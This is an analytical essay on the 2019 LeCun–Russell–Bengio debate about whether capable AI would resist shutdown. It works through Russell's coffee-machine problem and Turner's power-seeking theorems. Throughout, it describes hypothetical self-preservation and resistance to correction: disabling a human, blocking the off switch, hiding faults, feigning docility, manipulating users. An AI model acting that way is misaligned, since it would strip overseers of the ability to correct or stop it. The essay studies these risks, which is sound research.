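# The Comprehension Objection in the 2019 LeCun–Russell–Bengio Debate over AI Drives

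## The September 2019 exchange and the terms it used

In late September 2019, AI researchers argued in the comments under a Facebook post about whether a very capable machine could become dangerous even if no one gave it a drive to survive or dominate. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought this fear was misplaced. Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, thought the danger came from the way AI systems are ordinarily built, in which engineers choose a quantity and the machine makes it as large or as small as it can. Posts about AI risk were still linking to the exchange in 2023.

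The exchange began with an opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Tony Zador and LeCun published on 26 September 2019 on a blog network run by Scientific American. They argued that machines never evolved and so never acquired a survival instinct. They also listed new weapons, lost jobs and wider inequality as dangers of AI, and rated all of these as more worrying than an accidental robot takeover. LeCun shared the article on Facebook and on Twitter, where PennNETS (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account, reposted his announcement the next day.

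Most of what is now known about the comments comes from a copy that Ben Pace made for LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI risk (Pace 2019, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). The copy doesn't include the comments' dates. Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who was then working on a mathematical treatment of the same question, dates the debate to 26 September. A second selection from the thread, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, gives only "end of September", so the argument may have run over several days.

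### The participants and an earlier quarrel

LeCun was also a professor at New York University. He, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep neural networks. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the Montreal research institute MILA, moderated the thread and also argued in it. Russell taught computer science at Berkeley, and Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Francesca Rossi worked on AI ethics at IBM, and Richard Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Elliot Olds asked the question that started the argument. Yuri Barzov joined late and doubted that imperfect people could build a faultless machine. Neither copy gives more than the names of these last two.

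LeCun and Russell had clashed before. In spring 2017, Vanity Fair ran an article by Maureen Dowd on Elon Musk's fears about AI (Fortune, 2017). Dowd reported that LeCun had told the BBC there would be no Terminator scenario, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power or self-preservation. Russell told her that this was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms".

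A few days later, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported a different reason not to worry. LeCun told Castellanos that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence. This does not answer Russell's complaint, because a machine that is decades away could still be dangerous when it arrives. LeCun used both arguments again in 2019.

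He also pasted the Vanity Fair passage into the thread and complained that Russell had called him stupid. The passage does not contain that word, which was his reading of Russell's remark about simple terms. He said he had understood the argument all along, and thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. His reply shifted the dispute from what a machine would have reason to do to what its designers would let it do, and much of the thread stayed on that question.

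### The order of the moves

Olds began by telling LeCun that he had never answered the main worry, that power and survival help with almost any goal. Russell supported him with a toy problem about a machine that fetches coffee. Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five replies, ranging from safeguards in the objective to a second machine built to defeat the first. Zador doubted that killing people would be a good solution for the machine, and Russell answered that it was the best one in the problem as he had set it. LeCun compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes. Rossi then asked why anyone would build machines at odds with human values. Mallah replied that there were too many caveats to write down one by one and strong commercial reasons to sell early; Russell replied that the field was already building such machines. Bengio summed up both sides and suggested that they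 might differ over how much risk to accept, since LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell might not. He also worried about people who would unleash dangerous AI out of greed for power. LeCun answered that societies had been correcting the aims of children, companies and governments for millennia, and that machines would be easier because engineers can change their objectives directly. Bengio agreed that engineers had this control but could not rule out systems clever enough to foil it. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI to set the objectives, and Bengio objected that such learned judges tend to be biased. Russell cited Facebook's choice of objective and the fossil-fuel industry as cases where the wrong aim had already done harm. LeCun said that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, and listed points on which he and Russell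 perhaps agreed, most of them about the need to keep objectives open to revision. Bengio closed by saying that as agents gain power, mistakes in their aims do more harm and leave less time to react.

The comments appear here in the order Pace printed them. Facebook nests replies under one another, so this may not be the exact order in which people wrote them.

### What survives of the thread

Pace wrote that he had improved the formatting for clarity and fixed some typos, and he offered to make further changes for anyone he had quoted. Where his copy and the one at Parlons Futur overlap, the wording agrees almost everywhere, which is good evidence that he edited lightly. Pace's copy lacks an opening exchange about the physical limits of intelligence between LeCun and two commenters, Chris Rose and Emilio Frangella. The compiler at Parlons Futur kept that exchange but left out Rossi, Mallah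 and Barzov, and noted that many other people had taken part.

The omissions can obscure who said what. Russell's remark that the field builds misaligned machines "all the time" begins by quoting Rossi's question. The Parlons Futur selection omits her comment and places Russell's directly after LeCun's comment about brakes, so a reader would naturally attribute the question to LeCun. Pace's copy is more reliable on this point. The participants also quoted each other loosely. LeCun wrote that leaving out safeguards would be "unbelievably stupid", but Russell later quoted him as saying "extremely stupid".

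LeCun shared Pace's page on his own Facebook account, which started a second thread. In it, Zador argued with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A LessWrong reader posted a link to that thread under Pace's copy. Neither copy reproduces any of the discussion, so readers can see it only if Facebook still shows the post.

The record is also missing an online file in which Turner, who found the debate badly confused, annotated it comment by comment. In September 2024 he wrote that the file seemed to be lost and that he thought he had kept it under a university account he lost access to in 2022.

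With gaps this large, the fact that an argument doesn't appear in either copy is weak evidence that nobody made it, but its absence does mean that nobody can responsibly attribute it to a particular person.

### The terms

An objective is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximise or minimise. People in the thread also called it the objective function, and engineers speak of rewards and costs. A satellite navigation system, for example, might minimise travel time. LeCun also used the word for the laws, contracts and penalties by which a society steers companies and people, but he noted that a fine shapes a person's behaviour from outside, whereas engineers can rewrite a machine's objective itself.

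The thread never clarified whether "objective" meant the measure engineers use to train a system or something the finished system pursues. LeCun pointed out that the systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then did their task without further regard to the objective. Turner later came to think that treating a reward function as if it specified a goal was a serious mistake, because rewards during training shape what a system learns to do but don't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward.

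Russell stated his toy problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. An MDP has four parts: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each outcome. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

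A commuter's morning will do as an example. Suppose the bus takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while cycling always takes 30. If the reward is simply minus the number of minutes, the two choices come out as follows:

- Bus: −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) = −24
- Bicycle: −30

The bus is optimal. If the reward also includes a penalty of 100 for arriving after the start of a meeting in 35 minutes, the bicycle becomes optimal, because the bus is late one time in ten and its expected reward falls by 10 to −34. The roads are the same, and only the reward has changed. "Optimal" therefore always means optimal in the model as written, with its particular reward and probabilities. Russell used the word in this sense, but Zador was asking about the real world when he asked who had decided that switching off the human was optimal.

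An instrumental subgoal is something pursued because it helps to achieve another goal. Someone driving to visit a friend fills the tank because the car needs petrol, not because they value petrol for its own sake. Olds gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He argued that it would resist being shut down because it couldn't make money while switched off. Unlike petrol, which is useful only for certain journeys, staying switched on would help with nearly any task. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals lead a capable agent to the same few subgoals, including survival and gaining resources. Pace took his title from this term.

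Value alignment means making a system pursue what people want. A child told to clear the bedroom floor who pushes everything under the bed has followed the instruction but not done what the parent wanted. LeCun used upbringing as an example of people correcting such a mismatch, and Bengio applied the idea to companies, whose interests can diverge from the common good even when they obey the law. Nobody in the thread claimed the problem was solved. Rossi called it a research challenge and was more hopeful than Russell about it.

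The standard model is Russell's name for the practice of building machines that optimise a fixed objective which the designers assume they know in full. For example, if a social media feed selects posts to get the most clicks, anything else readers care about, such as whether a post is true, counts only so far as it affects clicks. Russell did not think better drafting would fix this approach, because he saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance. His alternative was an uncertain objective, where the machine aims at what people prefer but does not know what that is and learns it from their behaviour. This is roughly like a taxi driver who is unsure whether the passenger wants the quick road or the scenic one, and so asks.

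### Three arguments for not worrying

The case against alarm contained more than one argument, and the arguments were easy to confuse. Bengio, for instance, summarized LeCun and Zador as saying that people would be stupid to put dominance instincts into their machines. This summary combines a claim about where drives come from with a claim about how sensible engineers are, and either could be true without the other.

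The argument from missing instincts is that the survival instinct comes from evolution, so a machine will have no drive to preserve itself or to dominate unless somebody builds one in. The designers' good sense argument is that people able to build a very capable machine would include safeguard terms in its objective, meaning parts that penalise harmful behaviour. The comprehension objection is that a machine capable enough to be dangerous would also understand what its designers meant, and so would not harm them by misreading its goal.

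LeCun and Zador made the argument from missing instincts in their article, and LeCun repeatedly argued from the designers' good sense in the comments. The comprehension objection survives only in fragments, and no one states it outright in either copy of the thread. Rossi came nearest when she wrote that designers would give a coffee machine guidelines and priorities "so it can understand" that coffee is not worth a human life. In her version the understanding comes from what the designers put in, whereas the comprehension objection holds that it comes with the machine's intelligence, whether or not anyone provides it.

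## Self-preservation as an instinct and as a subgoal

Zador and LeCun asked in Scientific American why an AI would want to take over the world, and answered that it wouldn't. Their reasoning comes to four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals. Survival and reproduction became instincts, present in even the simplest nervous systems.
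3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. In AI, therefore, intelligence and survival are "decoupled", and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

Zador and LeCun thought people associate intelligence with the urge to dominate because humans descend from primates among whom intelligence helped win social dominance. By contrast, female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight over females, which Zador and LeCun took as a sign that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

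Russell had no need to dispute most of this. His coffee machine also has only the goal people gave it. The weak point is the step from "no evolved instinct" to "no drive to survive". Alex Turner, in the review he published as TurnTrout, objected that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other things might too. (He called the mistake affirming the consequent, though logicians would call it denying the antecedent.) To make the argument valid, Zador and LeCun would have to add that only natural selection can lead a machine to protect itself. Olds and Russell denied that, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

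### The coffee problem with numbers

Russell gave no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. The machine gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. A human nearby has a 0.05 chance of switching it off before it gets there. The machine also has a button that disables the human, and pressing it costs *c*, measured in the same units as the coffee. The two options come out as follows:

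- Leave the human alone: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- Press the button, then fetch the coffee: 1 − *c*

Pressing is better whenever *c* is below *p*, the chance of a switch-off, which is 0.05 here. In that case, the machine protects itself even though the reward contains no term for survival.

Russell claimed more than this. In the thread, as Pace copied it in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that the machine will necessarily press the button if the human has "some probability, however small" of switching it off. That holds only if the button is free:

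| Chance of switch-off | Cost of pressing | Leave alone | Press | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | Press |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Press |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Leave alone |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 | Press |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.98 | Leave alone |

In Russell's problem the coffee is the only source of reward, so pressing the button sacrifices nothing unless it delays or endangers the coffee. Even a short delay would break the claim in the many MDPs that discount later rewards. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step and pressing the button takes one step, pressing yields at most 0.99 of the original reward, and the machine does better to ignore any switch-off risk below 1%. Russell was therefore right about a button that takes no time and doesn't reduce the reward. His statement to Vanity Fair that "any risk to the coffee has to be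 countered" was too strong, because countering a risk makes sense only if doing so reduces the expected reward by less than the risk would.

How much the machine should give up to remove a risk depends on what it still has to gain. For a goal worth *V*, the threshold rises from *p* to *p* × *V*. If Olds's stock-market machine had 1,000 left to earn, it should be willing to spend up to 50 to remove the same 5% risk.

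One example is enough to refute the claim that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to protect itself. But it can't show how often real machines would be in this position, or whether they would then choose optimally. Designers could also raise *c* by penalising harm to people, which was LeCun's main answer.

### Retaliation and rarity

Zador disputed the assumption that the robot can disable the human without consequences. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he wrote, people may retaliate or build "protector robots" that are at least as well armed. Suppose that after the machine presses the button, someone stops it with probability *q* before the coffee arrives. Pressing is now worth 1 − *q* − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for pressing. With a switch-off risk of 0.05, pressing is the better choice only if *q* + *c* is below 0.05. If *c* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.1, pressing yields 0.89,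 compared with 0.95 for not pressing, so the machine should leave the human alone. This seems realistic for a household robot, since the chance that somebody would intervene after an attack on its owner is surely more than one in twenty.

Retaliation deters much less when shutdown is already likely. A machine with a 0.9 chance of being shut off before it finishes gets only 0.1 by doing nothing, so pressing is the better choice as long as *q* + *c* is below 0.9. The threat also works only if people can carry it out, and *q* falls as the machine gets better at evading or defeating them. Since the dispute was about very capable machines, Zador can't simply assume that *q* is large.

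He answered that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a machine that prevents anyone from ever switching it off. Russell's argument is stronger. In the coffee problem too, a forcefield is the better choice if it is easier than an attack. It spares the human, but the machine has still protected itself without any instinct to do so.

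Zador also claimed that such scenarios are rare. He thought the set of cases in which killing all humans is optimal is "probably close to a set of measure 0". A random draw almost never lands in a set of measure 0. He later compared the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4, with the killer robot as the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural, likely or good.

The coffee problem doesn't support the measure-zero claim. The condition for pressing is an inequality, so a range of values meets it. If *p*, *q* and *c* could each take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, *q* + *c* would be below *p* one time in six. Nobody knows how the real values are distributed, so this isn't a forecast, but it is well above zero. The comparison with 642 and −638 is also misleading. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 4 solves the equation equally well, whereas an optimiser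 ranks its options and takes the best, even if a person would find it unnatural. Zador may still be right that killing people is seldom the best option. He pointed out that it isn't a common solution in nature and doubted that it works in the long run. But a machine can resist shutdown without killing anyone, and Zador gave no reason to think that this would be rare.

### After the coffee arrives

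LeCun first replied to Bengio that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and then "you can turn it off". He is right in the problem as set out here, because after delivery the robot has nothing left to gain and would only lose *c* by pressing the button.

This gives a way to tell an instinct from a subgoal. A survival instinct can be modelled as an extra reward *w* for still being on at the end. A machine with this instinct would accept any loss of reward below 0.05 × (1 + *w*) to avoid a 5% risk of being switched off before delivery, and any loss below 0.05 × *w* to avoid the same risk after delivery. Without the instinct, *w* is zero, so the machine has no reason to avoid being switched off once the task is done.

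But many tasks don't end so soon. Suppose a machine is told to deliver one cup a day for 100 days, and each day there is a 5% chance that the human switches it off for good before it delivers. If the machine leaves the human alone, it delivers about 19 cups on average. If it disables the human on the first morning, it delivers all 100, so it should be willing to give up as many as about 81 cups to do so. The motive does vanish after the last cup, as LeCun said, but by then the human has been disabled for 100 days. If a machine is told to make as much money as possible, its task has no end at which the motive would vanish. LeCun's next reply, that designers would put safeguards into "open-ended objectives", may have been meant for such cases.

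### The orangutans

Later in the thread, LeCun argued that subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else one could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate.

The first part has some merit. In the coffee problem, a machine with an instinct for self-preservation will accept a larger penalty to stay on than a machine with only a subgoal. But the weaker motive can still be strong enough. If the penalty is 0.01, a 5% risk of not delivering the coffee is enough to make the machine disable the human, even without an instinct.

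Orangutans are also a poor test of how hard a mind would protect itself if survival were only a subgoal, because survival is hardwired in every animal, according to the article itself. Their lack of interest in dominance doesn't show that subgoals are weak either, since an animal that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others.

Turner singled out this argument in his review, and when a reader asked what was wrong with it, he answered that LeCun claimed too much. He noted that a subgoal serves the objective by definition, so it makes little sense to ask which is stronger. He guessed that LeCun meant that a machine's particular objective predicts its behaviour better than any general tendency to seek power. Turner allowed that orangutans are some evidence that minds of a certain kind don't put power first. But such a mind might behave differently if it were far more capable,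 or engineers might find it hard to build one.

Turner also offered a better version of the argument. Some fairly intelligent animals seek power and others don't, and designers will be trying to build machines that don't, so Turner asked why we should expect the result to be more like a human than like an orangutan. This is a fair question, but its force now comes from what the designers are trying to do, which makes it a form of the designers' good sense argument.

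### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner thought the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and a view about which objectives a machine might have. Zador's remark about measure zero was an informal answer to roughly this question.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a formal argument that self-preservation can arise as a subgoal. They cited Zador and LeCun's article for the view that worries about machines seeking power come from treating machines as human. They then fixed an environment and counted how many possible rewards favour each action.

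Suppose a machine can settle permanently in one of three states: off, in room A or in room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six possible orders. The off state gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the machine gets the highest long-run average reward by staying on. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on is best in nine-tenths of the possible orders. Survival itself earns no reward here, but staying on is usually best because it gives the machine access to more of the states that might have the highest reward.

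The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one action leads to a larger set of outcomes, which contains a matching copy of everything the other action offers. Any reward function that favours the action with fewer outcomes can then be turned into one that favours the action with more by swapping the rewards of the matching states. So at least as many reward functions favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other, which is the sense of "most" in the theorems.

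Turner and his co-authors defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best total reward the machine can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the machine is already there. The discount rate γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay, and E is the average over possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½. A state from which the machine can choose between two places to stay has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random draws.

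They applied the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, the policy with the highest long-run average reward avoids dying immediately, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues made the strong assumptions that the machine acts optimally and that its environment is finite and fully observable. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely but did not prove it, and they only conjectured that optimal machines would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also gave every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, though they acknowledged that designers usually try to choose a good reward rather than picking one at random.

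Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimal choice in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result depends instead on whether changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the decision. In one of their examples, a decision-maker chooses A if its parameter is 1 and B if it is any number from 2 to 6, so five of the six settings lead to B. A decision-maker that always chooses A is not retargetable, and the result doesn't apply to it. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presented this work as the step from optimal policies to learned ones. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar went further in 2023 and argued that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that "tends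 to" in Turner's theorems describes a range of possible objectives, not any particular machine.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Russell's coffee machine has no such competing concerns, because his example gives it only one goal.

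Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the machine only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Either engineers can remove the danger this way, or a sophisticated machine would recognise that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The same objection applies to the nine rooms above, where the result depends on drawing nine rooms and only one off state.

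Thorstad's last objection is to swapping values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. The mathematics treats both sets of values alike, but upbringing and training don't make them equally likely.

These objections limit what the theorems can predict about a particular machine, but the theorems are still relevant to the 2019 dispute. Under their assumptions, reasons to avoid shutdown are common across possible rewards and require no evolved instinct, which supports Olds and Russell. The theorems don't establish how often harming people would be optimal, so Zador could still be right that it is rare.

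### Will machines evolve after all?

Another objection to the evolutionary argument came from Dan Hendrycks, who in 2023 challenged its premise that AI stays outside natural selection. Selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some variants survive and spread better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argued that competing AI systems will meet all three conditions, and that selection will then favour selfish and dominant machines, as it often has among animals.

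In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich defend a qualified version of Zador and LeCun's view against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders produced many meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the result depends on who does the selecting. Human developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so on this account AI resembles a domesticated animal more than a wild one. But people have also bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources.

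Boudry returned to the subject in 2026 in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*. He argues that people should not expect AI systems to develop an instinct for self-preservation unless they let the systems evolve through blind natural selection. He still thinks current AI development looks much more like domestication.

This is plausible as a claim about instincts, but it does not answer Russell's argument, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly place instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. The omission matters when they consider a machine that pretends to be docile so that its developers will keep it. They reply that such deception already seems to presuppose selfishness. But a coffee-fetching machine would not need to be selfish to do this. If developers discard machines that look dangerous, looking harmless helps it to keep fetching coffee. Whether trained systems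 really resist shutdown is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested it on language models.

### Where understanding comes in

Neither side's argument depends on whether the machine understands people. The machine in Russell's problem may know that the human doesn't want to be disabled and that its designers never intended it. It still gets a reward of 1 for the coffee and a penalty of *c* for pressing the button, so its best choice stays the same. Understanding people better would sharpen its estimate of *p*, and might lower *q* by helping it foresee how they would retaliate. But it would value people's wishes for their own sake only if its reward depended on those wishes. Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't require understanding either, since a machine with no drive to protect itself would let people switch it off even if it had no idea why they wanted to.

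## Would designers build safeguards into the objective?

Russell's coffee machine has an objective with a single term, and LeCun's main answer was that no competent designer would write one like that. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he called the behaviour Russell feared "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". Spelled out, the designers' good sense argument needs four premises:

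1. People able to build a very capable machine will see that a careless objective could lead it to harm people.
2. They will know how to write safeguard terms that prevent the harm.
3. They will put those terms in before they let the machine act.
4. If they miss something, they will notice and correct it before the damage is beyond repair.

LeCun defended the argument mostly by saying that it would be stupid to leave the safeguards out. That is a reason to think designers will want safeguards, but they may not know how to write them, or may discover too late that the ones they wrote have gaps.

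### Five replies to Russell

LeCun's opening reply was that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once the coffee arrives. Nobody in the surviving thread answered this point. It implies that designers should give machines short tasks with a definite end, which would work for many household jobs. But even a short task may not have a clear end. If the reward depends on the coffee having arrived and the machine is only 99% sure that it has, staying on to check could still be worth up to 1% of the reward. A fixed deadline would remove that motive, but no deadline suits a machine that runs a power grid.

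He then turned to safeguard terms. Suppose the designers subtract 1 from the reward whenever the machine disables the human. Suppose also that the machine can block access to its off switch, at a cost of 0.01 in time and effort. With the same 5% chance of a switch-off as before, the options come out as follows:

| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.95 |
| Disable the human | 1 − 1 = 0 |
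| Block access to the off switch | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |

The penalty removes the machine's reason to disable the human, but it doesn't cover the barrier, so the machine blocks the switch. This is Zador's forcefield again, which Russell also wanted to avoid.

The designers can penalise blocking too. The machine may then find that it can talk the human out of switching it off, which lowers its score by 0.02, or work out of sight, which lowers it by 0.03. Either option still scores above 0.95. The designers have to cover every way of avoiding a switch-off that lowers the score by less than 0.05, and a more capable machine will find more of them. Mallah made this objection in general terms when he said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

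LeCun could have answered with a term aimed at the result instead of the means. Suppose the machine earns a reward *k* if the human switches it off, and delivering the coffee takes effort worth 0.02, so that a delivery is worth 0.98. The machine can also provoke the human into switching it off at once, which costs nothing:

- Leave the human alone: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × *k*
- Block the switch: 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97
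- Provoke the human: *k*

The machine does best by leaving the human alone whenever *k* is between 0.78 and 0.98, so one simple term solves this version of the problem. The range of values that work narrows as the machine gets more capable. If blocking the switch reduces its reward by only 0.001, *k* has to be between 0.96 and 0.98, and if blocking doesn't reduce its reward at all, no value works. The designers would also need to know how much each delivery is worth to the machine, which changes with the length of the walk.

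LeCun next replied that designers can add terms to the objective later, when they see bad behaviour they had not foreseen. He thought it would be incompetent not to provide for this, and compared it to the way education and laws shape people. This works only if someone notices the fault in time and the machine remains correctable. The coffee problem shows why it might not. Under its present objective, the machine expects a value of 0.99 if it blocks its switch. If the designers find the barrier and penalise it, the machine will go back to leaving the human alone, which its present objective values at only 0.95. If disguising the barrier would prevent this correction and reduce the value by only 0.02, the machine would still get 0.97. It therefore has the same kind of reason to resist a new term as to resist being switched off.

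LeCun answered that engineers can physically modify a machine's firmware. That gives them an advantage over a machine that doesn't anticipate the change. He also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and such systems had no reason to hide anything. But Russell was asking what would happen if engineers kept the same general plan and made the systems much better at achieving their objectives.

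LeCun's fourth reply was that even the most intelligent machine needs hardware and power, and that an unintelligent virus can kill a person. He was right that intelligence doesn't make anything invulnerable. But before people can attack a machine, they have to know that it has gone wrong, agree to act and be able to reach it. A program running on rented computers in several countries would be hard to reach. The virus example also shows how vulnerable people are, which a capable machine could exploit.

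Finally, LeCun proposed a second machine, built only to neutralise the first. He claimed that, with similar computing resources, it would win every time because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio inferred from Russell's joke about the American gun lobby that such defenders might make matters worse, since they would carry weapons and could have badly chosen objectives themselves. LeCun replied that he had in mind something like a police force with authority over AI systems only. This answers Bengio's worry about weapons but not the one about objectives. "Neutralise the dangerous machine" is an objective with one term, so the quickest way to achieve it might harm bystanders. The defender also has to recognise which machine is dangerous. LeCun (2024) repeated the idea in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, where he promised that the "Good Guys' AI police"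 would take down any evil AI.

He offered these measures as a series of backups, which help a great deal if they fail independently. Four independent defences that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in 10,000. Here the failures are likely to coincide, because if a machine can hide a fault from its designers, they will not add a term to its objective, attack its hardware or send a second machine after it.

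### Cars without brakes

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He wrote that this is true, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

Car makers fit brakes, so the comparison supports the claim that engineers want their products to be safe. But engineers also know exactly what a brake has to do and can measure the stopping distance on a test track, and the car will not look for a way around its brakes. Car makers also gain nothing commercially by leaving brakes out, because a car without them crashes on its first drive. A machine with a gap in its safeguards may work well for months, and a firm in a hurry can sell it in the meantime, which was Mallah's other worry.

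Later in the thread, LeCun gave examples that were awkward for his own argument. Early jetliners lost wings, he wrote, early cars had no seat belts, and roads had no speed limits. The engineers who built those planes and cars were not stupid, but they still learned much of what they needed to know from accidents. LeCun regarded this as normal for a new technology. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he has since used aviation as a model for AI, comparing the level of risk to that of airplane safety, with careful engineering and regulation. Learning from accidents works as long as people can still apply the lesson after each one, and LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether that would always be the case.

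### Facebook's clicks

Russell argued that people were already building machines with the wrong objectives. One of his examples was software that chooses what to show people on social media to get the most clicks. Another was Google's photo-labelling software, which in 2015 had labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as gorillas. If engineers minimise the total number of errors, a grossly insulting error counts no more than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

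LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and, about two years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts directly from publishers. He took this to show that people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear.

Russell thought LeCun had supported Russell's own argument, since Facebook had stopped optimizing for clicks because they were the wrong objective. He argued that capable engineers had chosen that objective for a platform that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and the company had dealt with them, partly by removing the financial incentive for clickbait.

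Both men had a point, because they were testing different premises. The episode counts against the claim that clever designers will put the right terms into the objective before they let a system act, but it supports the idea that they can correct a mistake afterwards. LeCun doesn't say, though, how much harm occurred or how long it lasted before the company acted. The system also had no means of resisting. Software that ranks posts doesn't plan for its engineers changing the ranking, so this case is little evidence that designers could correct a machine that does plan for such changes.

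Russell added two reservations. He assumed the platform was still optimising some fixed objective, and he thought no one could switch it off because it belonged to a profit-maximising company. He compared the problem to what economists call externalities, the harms that a seller's price leaves out. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but it is much harder to measure how far a system has changed what people believe or want, and so to know what penalty to add. Russell warned that a system that learns by trial and error from people's reactions will learn to manipulate them if that raises its reward.

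### Children, companies and the law

LeCun saw correcting bad objectives as an old problem that humanity had handled for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave. Laws add penalties, so that "don't steal" becomes an instrumental subgoal for anyone who wants to stay out of prison. The wish for social acceptance works similarly. Societies even correct corporations and governments, which he called superhuman and super-intelligent. He admitted that this sometimes fails, and he considered those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

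The analogy with law is least reassuring for powerful entities, where safeguards matter most. Law restrains thieves because the police are stronger than they are. It restrains large companies less well, and Bengio noted that very powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. He suggested that governments should fine companies for harming the common good even when they break no specific law. Similarly, he hoped that machines that learned values would handle unforeseen cases better than machines given a list of rules. He also concluded that no person, company or AI should become too powerful, which doesn't follow from LeCun's confidence that law can manage powerful entities.

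LeCun also claimed that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat, and which nobody designed. He described the corporation as a machine for maximising a fixed objective. He said fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had run a campaign that outwitted the rest of the human race, winning in the real world even though they lost the academic argument. He had just attended a National Academy of Sciences meeting on techniques for controlling the climate. He reported a consensus there that developing ways to reflect sunlight was too dangerous, because the companies would use them to justify burning more carbon.

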